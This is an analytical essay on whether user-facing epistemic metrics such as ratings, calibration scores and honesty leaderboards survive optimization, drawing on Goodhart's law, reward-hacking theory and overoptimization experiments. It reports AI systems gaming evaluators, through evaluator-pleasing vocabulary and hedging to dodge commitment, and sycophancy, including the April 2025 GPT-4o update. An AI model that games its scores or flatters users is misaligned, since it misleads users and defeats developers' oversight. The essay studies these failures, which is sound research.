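# Whether any user-facing epistemic metric can survive optimization pressure

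## What counts as a user-facing epistemic metric, and what optimizing one means

A user-facing epistemic metric is a score for how well an AI tool informs the people who use it. Examples include thumbs-up ratings on a chatbot's answers, tests of whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right, and public rankings of models by honesty. Each is a proxy for whether users end up with more accurate beliefs, which is much harder to observe. According to Goodhart's law, an adage from economics, a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. If this is always true, developers who set out to raise one of these scores will raise it without making users better informed.

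This question is somewhat urgent because large language models, the systems behind chatbots, now do much of the work that search engines used to do. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes these models as "epistemic agents" that select the information people receive and give them specialized personal advice, so their reliability directly affects people's choices. Users have trouble checking that reliability themselves, so scores serve as a substitute. Someone who asks whether two drugs interact, for example, usually asks because they don't know, and so can't easily grade the reply.

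### Goals, proxies and three kinds of score

Our goal is for the tool to leave users with truer, better-calibrated and better-reasoned beliefs. Nobody can observe this directly across millions of conversations, so developers rely on a measurable score that stands in for the goal, called a proxy or metric. A metric is epistemic when the goal it stands in for is the quality of users' beliefs or reasoning, which rules out metrics such as minutes spent in an app. A metric is user-facing when it comes from users' own reactions or beliefs, or when someone publishes it to help users choose between tools.

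A proxy's most important property is how it ranks outputs. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines a misspecified proxy as one that does not rank outputs as the true objective would.

Users' ratings are the easiest epistemic metrics to collect and the most plentiful. A rating may be a thumbs up or down, a choice between two answers, or a vote on whether a note is helpful. It records what someone thinks of an answer when they read it, and at that moment a confident wrong answer can look the same as a confident right one.

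Other metrics compare a model's output with checkable answers or later outcomes. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) introduced KalshiBench, which takes questions from a prediction market, where people bet on future events, and compares models' probabilities with what happened. It tests calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if events to which it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The usual measure is expected calibration error. To compute it, researchers sort answers into bands by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and success rate in each band, and average the gaps, giving fuller bands more weight. A perfect score is zero. The five models tested had errors between 0.12 and 0.40, all from overconfidence, and calibration error differed threefold among models of similar accuracy.

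Researchers can also test the users instead of the model. *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), from the research organization Forethought, suggests experiments on whether people answer questions about a topic better or worse after talking with an AI about related topics. Of all the scores discussed here, this comes closest to the goal, but it is slow and requires human participants.

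Published leaderboards turn such measurements into a ranking. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) ranks fourteen models on 3,000 shared items by an "Epistemic Honesty Quotient" with three parts: how often the model shows restraint, how often it avoids a confident falsehood, and how well calibrated its substantive answers are. The totals run from 0.31 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.81 for Claude-5-Sonnet. Sonnet had the best calibration, while Claude-4.5-Haiku showed the most restraint of any model but was only middling on calibration. Anyone who picks a model by its total accepts the index's trade-off between those qualities, probably without noticing.

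A metric can fail to measure what it is meant to measure even before anyone optimizes it. *The Polite Liar* (2025) makes this complaint about calibration, which describes a probability distribution the user never sees. A model's internal confidence can match its accuracy exactly while its prose contains no qualifiers, so the reader of any one answer comes away more certain than the model's probabilities justify. The complaint is weaker against a test that scores the confidence a model expresses to the user in words.

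### Where optimization pressure comes from

Optimization pressure is anything that systematically favours higher scores. The most direct source is training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate a model's answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments. They then train the first model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains that developers use a reward model because questions like "How helpful is this response?" need careful human checking, which costs too much to do for every answer in training.

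*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a small legal-reasoning experiment in which researchers trained a model on a poor score, one built from surface features of legal writing. The model became wordier, used more citations and jargon, and avoided committing to an answer. The paper also proves that never committing is the best policy when a score measures only surface features and doesn't penalize abstaining.

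Optimization pressure can occur without training. A developer can have a fixed model write many answers, score them all and return the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n. As the number of candidates grows, the search turns up rarer answers, including some that score higher than they should. A company that builds several versions of a model and releases the one with the best ratings applies the same kind of pressure, more slowly.

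Product teams also optimize through design, by rewriting a tool's standing instructions, tone and layout and keeping what scores well. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) describes a working system that had to identify defects and explain its reasoning. One change to the prompt raised the share of explanations that passed the system's evaluator from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change. The new prompt had only adopted vocabulary that the evaluator rewarded. A team that keeps whatever scores well can exploit a weakness in the evaluator without knowing that it exists.

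The last source is outsiders, people who neither build the tool nor use it in good faith but care about the result. The psychologist Donald Campbell (1976, reprinted 2011) expected that once communities knew how officials would use their answers to opinion surveys, there would be campaigns to get people to reply in a particular way, and something like ballot-box stuffing. Outsiders could manipulate a helpfulness vote in the same ways if it decides which correction millions of readers see.

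Gaming is raising the metric without raising the goal, whether or not anyone intends it. Overoptimization is the worse stage at which the metric still rises while the goal falls. Wahi's prompt is a case of gaming, since the score improved greatly while the defect-finding neither improved nor got worse.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, stated his law half as a joke in a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers, identifies "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience" as the first to mention it. According to the law, as quoted in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), a regularity found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by people who want to use it as a means of control. Goodhart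 was thinking of a fairly stable relation that the Bank of England had found around 1970 between the amount of money in the British economy, incomes and interest rates. The relation seemed stable enough to guide policy, but it broke down within a couple of years. Much the same happened in other countries, and the measure of money that failed worst was nearly always the one the central bank had chosen as its indicator.

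This can happen even when the regularity is not a fluke. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) gives the example of wedding ring sales, which might well predict births a year or so later because people buy rings, marry and have children. If a government restricted ring sales to slow population growth, the correlation would break down and the policy would fail, because couples can marry without a ring and have children without marrying.

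Campbell reached a parallel law through his work on evaluating social programmes, in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, a version of which he presented in May 1974. He wrote that the more officials use a quantitative indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the process it monitors. He called his evidence mostly anecdotal, but his examples are good. Some American police departments were under pressure to improve their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes they solved. Officers could raise it by not recording complaints until they had solved them, or by letting a burglar caught in the act confess to other burglaries in return for a lighter sentence. The more burglaries he confessed to, the better the deal. In Texarkana, a school programme paid outside contractors according to pupils' test gains, and the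 contractors taught the answers to the test.

Neither law was absolute as first stated. Goodhart described a tendency, and Campbell thought that some indicators, such as the American census and the cost-of-living index, seemed relatively immune to distortion and that researchers ought to find out why. The blunter version that most people know came later, from Strathern's (1997) *'Improving ratings'*, an anthropological study of auditing in British universities: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

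*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) proves that, under five assumptions, an optimized AI system will put too little effort into the aspects of quality that its evaluation leaves out. One of the assumptions is that any evaluation covers only some aspects of quality. The theorem is narrower than the claim that people or machines will exploit every proxy they optimize, though the paper comes close to that claim when it calls the exploitation of AI scoring systems "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug". Neglect of unmeasured aspects is a serious problem for an epistemic metric, which always leaves something out. But the system can still improve enough on the measured aspects to leave its users better off than before. Whether it does depends on what the metric omits and how hard developers optimize for it.

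### Two ways for a metric to survive

A metric can "survive" optimization in two senses. It survives as a target if raising it still advances the goal, and as a gauge if people can still use it to tell better systems from worse ones after developers have reacted to it. A developer who trains on a calibration score needs a target, while a hospital choosing between two AI assistants needs only a gauge.

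A metric can succeed as a target but fail as a gauge, or the reverse. Suppose every developer trains models to spot false premises in users' questions, the models really do learn to spot them, and all of them now score 98% on the standard test. The test has succeeded as a target but is nearly useless as a gauge, because it no longer separates the systems. Now suppose instead that every developer finds the same trick and gains the same ten points from it. Users gain nothing, so the score has failed as a target, but the ranking is unchanged because, as Wahi points out, adding a constant to every score preserves the order. I would not expect this second situation to last long in practice, since some developers will game the test harder than others and overtake better systems.

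Campbell wrote that once the Texarkana test scores became the goal of teaching, they lost their "value as indicators" and distorted the teaching.

### Forethought's epistemic virtue evals

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (December 2025) includes a plan that combines nearly all of this. It proposes "epistemic virtue evals", an open suite of tests with regular leaderboards that journalists could report on.

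Part of the suite would consist of flip tests. To test for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, an evaluator asks the same question twice and changes only the view the user seems to hold. If the model's judgment shifts with the user's view, the size of the shift measures the sycophancy. The same method can expose a model's bias towards its own maker. The evaluator swaps the company's name for a rival's in an otherwise identical scenario and checks whether the verdict changes.

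For calibration, the suite would use proper scoring rules, which give a forecaster the best expected score only if it reports the probability it actually believes. The clarity test would penalize hedging that hides what the model is committed to, the habit that the legal model in *Better Call Reward* acquired. The precision test, the strictest, would have an evaluator extract every claim that a careful reader could reasonably attribute to the model, check each against sources, and mark the model down even for sentences that are true on one reading and false on another. Forethought imagines a "pedantic mode" in which a model would write to that standard.

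Publishing the evals is supposed to inform users, who then favour more trustworthy systems, which leads developers to build more of them. Forethought concedes that most people will never look at the rankings, and aims at the journalists and other opinion-formers who might. It also expects developers to train towards the tests, because in AI "you get what you can measure". So the suite would have to survive both as a gauge for people who read the leaderboard and as a target for the companies on it. Forethought recognises the danger, and suggests in passing that evaluators vary their methods from time to time.

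Its argument for going ahead anyway is that an attempt to measure epistemic virtue should do at least somewhat better than no attempt, and that requiring a "true" eval that captured everything would set a needlessly high bar. Developers already have tests for other properties of AI systems, and commercial incentives may push them towards engagement. The argument is persuasive as long as the flawed eval does no harm. If developers overoptimized for it, users would be worse off than its scores implied, and might trust the tool more because of those scores.

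Forethought's 2026 essay *AI for AI for Epistemics* considers what happens when AI systems do much of the research and development behind tools for finding out what is true, so that anyone with enough computing power can improve such a tool very quickly. The essay warns of "epistemic misalignment", in which powerful tools could steer people's thinking away from the truth without anyone noticing, because developers have optimized them hard for something subtly different. It suggests that most tools can become fairly useful without this problem. The problem arises when developers try to make them very good but can't reliably tell what "very good" is.

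How soon that happens depends on the subject. Forecasts can eventually be checked against outcomes, and Forethought worries less about them, at least over short horizons. It worries most about conceptual research, where an explanation may satisfy readers without clarifying anything. People judge such work poorly in the moment, so training that rewards whatever they find helpful could easily favour persuasiveness over truth.

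## Why a proxy comes apart from its goal when it is optimized

Forethought expects most tools to go wrong only when developers try to make them very good instead of fairly good. Researchers have worked out some of the mathematics of why a proxy would behave like that. They usually start from a model in which the metric is simply the goal plus an error:

M = G + E

For a chatbot's answer, G could be how much the answer improves the reader's beliefs, M the rating the reader gives it, and E everything else that affected the rating, such as a friendly tone or the reader's mood. Optimizing means looking for answers with a high M. Some answers have a high M because G is high and others because E is high, so the search selects for both, and the result depends on how much of each it finds.

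### Normal errors

Suppose that G and E are independent and both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Among answers that score m, the expected goal is then m/2, because G and E vary equally and each accounts for half of the score on average. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule that the goal's share of any gain in the score equals its share of the variance, Var(G)/(Var(G) + Var(E)).

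So choosing from more answers still yields better ones, although the gap between score and quality widens. The highest-scoring of 100 answers has an expected score of about 3.5 and an expected quality of about 1.8. For the highest-scoring of 10,000, the figures are about 5.4 and 2.7.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies the correlation between metric and goal among only the highest scorers. It proves that with normally distributed errors, this correlation falls to zero as the cut-off gets stricter, though extremely slowly. The highest scorers have nearly equal scores but still differ in quality, so the order among them is mostly luck. The metric is still worth optimizing in this case, but it gradually becomes less useful for comparing the top scorers. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls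 this the benign case.

### Heavy tails

Large errors may be much more common than they would be under a bell curve. To score above 5, a useless answer, with a G of 0, needs an error above 5, while an excellent answer, with a G of 1, needs an error above 4. How much this difference helps the excellent answer depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. The table shows how many times more likely the excellent answer is to score above different thresholds.

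| Type of error | Bar at 2 | Bar at 5 | Bar at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 7 | 110 | 15,000 |
| Exponential | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Power law | 5.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 |

For the power law, the chance of an error above x is x^(−2.5), a rate of decline that El-Mhamdi and Hoang use in their charts. With normal errors, raising the bar increases the excellent answer's advantage. With exponential errors, the advantage stays the same, so beyond a certain point extra selection achieves nothing. With power-law errors, the advantage shrinks towards zero, because an error large enough to lift an answer over a bar of 10 usually lifts it well over, and one extra point of quality rarely makes the difference.

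El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove this for a goal uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If the metric's errors follow an exponential distribution, the expected value of the goal levels off as selection on the metric gets stricter. If the errors follow a power law, it rises at first and then falls back to the average for unselected candidates. In the example they plot, the correlation between metric and goal is above 0.99 before selection.

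They also offer a rule of thumb for how selective one can safely be when errors have heavy tails. With a correlation of 0.9, it is unwise to select fewer than about the top 49% of candidates. With 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is rough because the damage also depends on the goal's distribution. When the goal follows a power law with a thinner tail than the error's, the damage in their example begins only when about one candidate in four million is selected. If the goal has the heavier tail, there is no damage, and the metric becomes an excellent guide at the very top, because almost all extremely high scores belong to candidates that are extremely good.

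The two papers use "strong" differently. In the 2024 paper, Goodhart's law is strong whenever further optimization harms the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi call the law weak if the goal stalls below its maximum and strong only if optimization drives the goal to its minimum. By their definition, the slide back to the average counts as a weak case.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the gain vanishes for a broad class of heavy-tailed errors, as long as the error is independent of the goal and its tail is sufficiently heavier than the goal's. To test whether real reward models have this problem, they had a chat model write 16,000 short texts and scored them with an open reward model. The scores roughly followed a bell curve, which suggests that the errors have light tails too.

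Many user-facing metrics, such as thumbs-up rate and calibration error, have a fixed range, so they can't have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded score prevents the catastrophe they describe. Reward models trained on such ratings usually have no upper limit on their scores, so the danger can return in training. But I think heavy tails are probably not the main threat to epistemic metrics.

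### Errors that depend on the goal

Light tails are no protection if the size of the error depends on the goal. In a footnote, Kwa and colleagues give an example where the goal V follows the standard normal distribution. The error is normal with mean zero and variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. Raters would produce this pattern if they judged very good and very bad answers perfectly but were erratic about middling ones.

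As the bar, t, rises, nearly all the answers that clear it are middling ones with large errors in their favour, because superb answers that could clear it on merit are far rarer. Among the middling answers, the chance of clearing the bar grows with V roughly as e^(tV/4), so as t increases, those that clear it are concentrated near the top of the range, where V is 1. The limit of the expected goal is therefore 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues print. With either limit the gain stalls, whereas independent errors of the same kind would have let it grow forever.

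The expected goal is lower on the way to the limit than at the limit itself. Numerical integration gives an expected goal of about 0.74 among answers that score above 1, 0.57 among those above 2, 0.34 above 3 and 0.32 above 4. It then rises slowly, reaching only 0.57 when the bar is at 10. Raising the bar from 1 to 4 would therefore more than halve the average quality of the answers that pass. This is overoptimization, and it happens even though the metric has no heavy tails and is right on average at every level of quality.

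El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a harsher case. The proxy's error also averages zero at every level of the goal, and its variance is the same everywhere, but extreme errors are more common when the outcome is worse. This alone lets optimization push the goal's expected value down without limit. An epistemic metric would have a flaw of this sort if raters usually marked misinformation down but occasionally gave a piece of it an extremely high rating.

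Dependence between a metric's error and the goal is not always harmful. If the two are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that optimizing the metric keeps raising the goal, whatever the correlation between them. So a metric that consistently overrates or underrates good answers is not much of a worry. A metric that is much less reliable for some kinds of answer than for others is worse, because optimizing for high scores will favor the answers it judges least reliably.

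A tool can also create such errors by changing its users. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender that shows someone 100 items in a row, each just a number, and asks after each one whether the next should be higher or lower. The person's taste drifts towards what they have already seen, and the metric underestimates this drift. The metric and the goal had a correlation of 0.8 across the candidate algorithms. But out of 100,000 candidates, the one with the highest metric scored 986 on the goal, while the best scored 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't treat this toy model as evidence about real products, but a chatbot whose users come to prefer the views it keeps giving them would pose the same problem.

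### What the metric leaves out

In all these models the metric measures the whole goal, with noise, but most real metrics measure only part of it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) studies a proxy that depends on only some of the features that matter. Optimizing such a proxy can make the true outcome arbitrarily bad, according to the summary of the result in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022). The original proof assumes that each extra unit of a feature is worth less than the one before, and that getting more of one feature requires giving up more and more of the others.

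For example, suppose that an answer can have at most 200 words, some of which explain a claim and some of which describe its uncertainty. Let the answer's value to the reader be the logarithm of the number of explanation words plus the logarithm of the number of uncertainty words, so that both kinds matter and have diminishing returns. Raters reward only explanation. The system starts with 50 words of each kind.

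At first the answer has room for 100 more words. The system fills it with explanation, and the value rises by 1.1. After that, any further explanation has to replace caveats. At 190 words of explanation and 10 of caveats, the value is 0.3 below where it started, and at 199 and 1 it is 2.5 below. The rating rises throughout. In the first stage it rises along with the value, so an evaluator who saw only that stage would have good reason to trust it.

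*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium* predicts that unmeasured qualities will be neglected. This neglect turns into harm when those qualities compete with the measured ones for something scarce, such as space or the reader's patience. Caveats compete with explanation for space and also make an answer sound less confident. Accuracy and clear layout mostly don't compete, so a metric that counted only one of them would do less damage to the other.

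### Why almost no proxy is completely safe

Skalse and colleagues ask when a proxy can be optimized by any amount without turning against its goal. They compare policies, meaning complete ways for a system to behave. A proxy is hackable if one policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the goal. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and improving the proxy score can never lower the goal score.

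The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it ignores the kitchen, because a choice of rooms that scores higher on it is never worse for the owner.

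That last claim holds only if the robot never chooses its actions at random. If it can, the proxy is hackable. For example, a policy of cleaning the attic half the time and otherwise doing nothing has an expected proxy score of 0.5, while a policy of always cleaning the kitchen scores zero. Yet the owner would rather have a clean kitchen every time than a clean attic half the time.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies (those that can act at random), a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the goal does or gives every policy the same score, which makes it useless. The result still holds when the set includes only policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic. This is the relevant result for training language models, which are stochastic policies because they choose their words by probability.

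Skalse and colleagues prove that if there are only finitely many policies, a useful unhackable proxy exists that isn't just a copy of the goal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a small correction to their theorem. If each policy is plotted as a point according to how often it takes each action in each situation, the points must not all lie on one line. The simplest counterexample to the original wording has just two policies. Any proxy that distinguishes between them either ranks them as the goal does, which makes it a copy, or reverses the ranking, which makes it hackable.

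Training a model corresponds roughly to the case of an infinite set, because training can move the model to any of a continuum of policies. A hospital choosing among five AI assistants has a finite set, so a safe metric can exist, although the theorem doesn't identify it.

The impossibility result shows that we can almost never guarantee that a proxy is unhackable, but it doesn't tell us how much harm to expect. A proxy counts as hackable if it reverses the goal's ranking of any two policies, even by a tiny amount and even if no developer would ever produce those policies. Skalse and colleagues admit that this definition may be too strict and that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking".

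### Overoptimization curves

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured the harm directly with models from the GPT-3 family. They replaced human raters with a large "gold" reward model and treated its score as the goal. They used the gold model to label the better answer in each pair and trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimized a language model against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

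The gold score rose and then fell, in a pattern that two formulas describe well:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in the gold score, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy and the method. The distance d measures how far optimization has moved the language model, and is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimized model and the original. The KL divergence, which is zero for identical models, is the average of the logarithm of the ratio between the optimized model's probability of giving an answer and the original model's, taken over the optimized model's answers.

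Setting each curve's slope to zero gives its peak, which is at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. The whole gain is gone at twice the peak distance for best-of-n and at about 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning. In best-of-n, d grows slowly with the number of answers, from 2.4 for the best of 1,000 to only 3.2 for the best of 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

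Independent normal errors can't produce a curve that turns down. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the search finding answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were better throughout its training data, a proxy will keep scoring longer answers higher even after length stops helping. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so optimization could go further before the gold score started to fall. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

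Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and the larger one did not exploit the proxy's weaknesses much sooner. It started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same. This is mildly reassuring, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The researchers also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that the formulas might fail for models that could.

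A more serious limitation for epistemic metrics is that the gold model was only an imitation of human judgment. The experiment measured how far a proxy diverges from the judgments it was trained to predict. If those judgments are a poor guide to whether readers end up better informed, the benefit to readers could peak earlier than the gold model's score did.

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026) examines how much optimization a given amount of rating data can support. It models the quality of possible answers as normally distributed. A set of M comparisons covers at most 2M answers and contains no information about the rest, so the most a developer can do with it is find the best of those 2M. The best of many normal draws improves only as the square root of the logarithm of their number. The achievable gain is therefore roughly proportional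 to √min(log M, K), where K is the KL divergence the developer allows.

The practical advice is to let K grow in proportion to log M. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 about doubles log M, so it justifies about twice the KL divergence and should raise the achievable gain by about 40%. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula over that range, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. It fitted well, and much better than a formula in which the gain grew with M or √M, though for the smallest proxy a formula using log M without the square root fitted about as well. They used best-of-n and a similar reweighting of sampled answers, so they have not tested the rule on models that developers actually train, nor have they tested it with human raters.

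### Limiting the pressure

If the goal rises before it falls, developers can stop optimizing early. More often, they subtract a penalty from the reward in proportion to the KL divergence, which discourages the model from moving far from where it started. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this had the same effect as stopping early, since the gold score at any given distance was the same with or without the penalty. They caution that the result may be sensitive to the training settings.

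A KL penalty can be exploited if errors have heavy tails. Suppose a model gives an answer with an error above 1,000 once in a billion times, and optimization raises this to once in a thousand. The average score rises by at least 1, yet the KL divergence is only about 0.013, less than a tenth of the divergence from picking the better of two answers. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed errors, there are always policies that achieve an arbitrarily high score with arbitrarily small divergence and no real improvement. However, when they searched for extreme answers to exploit in an open reward model, the best ones scored only slightly higher than ordinary answers and were so improbable that using them would have made the KL divergence very large.

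*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) recommends a different measure of distance, and its account of what makes a good proxy seems more useful than unhackability. People choose a proxy because it tracks the goal in the situations they have in mind. In traffic, for example, a higher average speed usually means shorter journeys. So the paper defines a proxy by its correlation with the goal under a "base policy", such as the model before optimization. Optimizing the proxy counts as hacking if the result achieves less of the goal than the base policy did.

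There is a proof that staying close to the base policy guarantees a minimum improvement in the goal. If the proxy and the goal are measured in standard deviations and have correlation r, the proxy equals r times the goal plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with the goal and has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). When the model moves a distance D from the base policy, the average of the remainder can shift by at most √(1 − r²) × D, so any rise in the proxy beyond that must come from the goal.

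With a correlation of 0.9, for instance, the remainder can account for at most 0.44 × D. If the proxy rises by one standard deviation while the model moves a distance of 1, the goal must have risen by at least 0.63. If the model had to move a distance of 3 to get the same rise, the goal might not have risen at all.

Here D is the square root of the chi-squared divergence, which is the average squared proportional change in how often the base policy's behaviours occur. This closes the loophole, because making a one-in-a-billion answer a million times more common produces a chi-squared divergence of about 1,000. Laidlaw and colleagues tested their approach on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and a language model trained on human feedback. Chi-squared penalties often achieved more of the true goal than KL penalties, and their results depended less on the penalty strength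 the developer chose.

The guarantee requires an estimate of r. For an epistemic metric, that means testing what ordinary users believe after using the tool, which is slow, but a sample of users is enough. Stopping early also requires some way to track the goal, since the metric alone doesn't show when the peak has passed. A second measure that the developer never trains on could provide this. Averaging several metrics would also help by reducing the part of their error that is independent.

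Maier, Maier and David (2025) are more pessimistic. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, they argue that nobody can tell in advance when further optimization will start to harm the goal, that the harmful form of Goodhart's law is plausibly the default under strong optimization, and that developers of general-purpose AI therefore need a principled limit on how far they optimize. They are right that the theorems don't identify this point for any real metric. But the decline can sometimes be predicted, at least in part. Gao and colleagues used results from milder optimization to predict how the gold score would change, which they could do because they were able to measure the goal along the way.

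The theory refutes optimizing an imperfect proxy without limit, but not using one at all. A developer can expect users to gain if they have checked that the metric tracks users' beliefs in ordinary conversations, and if they keep the optimized model close to the one that produced those conversations. How far the model can safely move depends on how good the metric was at the start and on what besides the truth earns a high score.

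## What happens when user approval is the target

When users rate answers, those that please or convince them score well, whether or not they are true. The users grading the tool are also the people it is supposed to inform, so someone with a mistaken belief may mark a correction down because of that belief. Ratings can therefore be least reliable where people most need the truth.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists several reasons why user ratings are unreliable. People like to have their views confirmed. They grade an answer at once, though the harm from bad advice may take weeks to appear. They often can't see everything the system did, and a few may reward bad behaviour on purpose. Paid annotators share some of these weaknesses, but a model in training usually has no information about which annotator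 will grade an answer, whereas a user's own messages can reveal a lot about how that user will grade.

### How people rate flattering advice

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where a Reddit community had judged their side to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the community. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either affirmed or challenged them.

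Participants rated the flattering replies about 9 to 15% higher in quality. They trusted the flattering chatbot more and rated themselves 13% more likely to come back to it. Those who had read flattery felt 43 to 62% more "in the right" than the others after the imagined disputes, and 25% more after the live chats. They were also less willing to apologize or make amends.

The imagined disputes had a crowd's verdict for comparison, so the flattery plausibly made people's judgment worse. In the live chats, nobody knows who was right, and some people who left more certain may have been correct. The experiments also had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as support. The experiments tested judgments about quarrels, and factual beliefs might respond differently.

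Cheng and colleagues found that eleven models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. When the Reddit community had judged the person asking to be in the wrong, the models still sided with that person in 51% of cases. These rates describe a generation of models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, that developers have since replaced, though people's liking for flattery has probably changed less than the models have.

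### How optimization magnifies a small preference

A modest preference for agreement can have a large effect once developers train on it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. They consider a prompt that reveals a user's false belief, which an answer either agrees with or corrects. Ideally, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty multiplies each answer's probability by e^(br), where r is the answer's reward and b is the strength of optimization, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

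If every agreeing answer earns one point more than every correcting answer, the odds of agreement grow by a factor of e^b. The table shows how often the model would agree after training, given how often it agreed before.

| Strength b | Agreed 20% of the time before | Agreed 1% of the time before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 65% | 6.9% |
| 3 | 83% | 17% |

Shapira and colleagues note that a model confident of the facts is nearly immune to learning flattery, because it rarely agrees with a user's mistake and so gives training few such answers to reinforce. The right-hand column shows that this protection weakens as optimization gets stronger. Under strong optimization, a few flattering answers with exceptionally high scores can also make agreement more common, even if corrections score higher on average.

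To see how often reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's wrong suggestion or a challenge such as "Are you sure?". For each prompt, they had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers, then scored them with public reward models. Agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger samples made the model more sycophantic on those prompts and more truthful on the rest.

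Approval can survive as a target on some questions and fail on others, so the effect on users depends on which questions they ask. The researchers instructed the model to agree or to correct, so the proportions may differ for answers it gives without those instructions.

They also conjecture, but haven't tested, that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt grades the answer, since that person holds the mistaken belief and an independent grader may not. If they are right, users' thumbs-up ratings are a worse target than paid annotators' judgments, even if both groups are equally careful.

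Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is (1/b) log(A/C), where A and C are the averages of e^(br) over agreeing and correcting answers. In the table's example, this penalty is exactly one point. But to apply it, a developer needs to detect agreement reliably and know that the user is wrong. They warn that a model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes, which would make the detector another proxy to game.

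### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the best-known failure in a real product, an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI responded on Sunday by changing the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

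The update combined changes involving fresher data, the chatbot's memory of its users, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift. It called this an early assessment and gave no results from training the same model without the ratings, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed to the update's failure.

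OpenAI's checks before the launch failed too. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. So did an A/B test, which compared the ratings, preferences and usage of a small group trying the new model with those of other users. These measures are similar to the signal that OpenAI had just added to training. If an answer earns an undeserved thumbs-up in training, similar answers will probably earn one in the test. The test could confirm that users liked the model, but it was badly suited to detecting whether they liked it for the wrong reasons.

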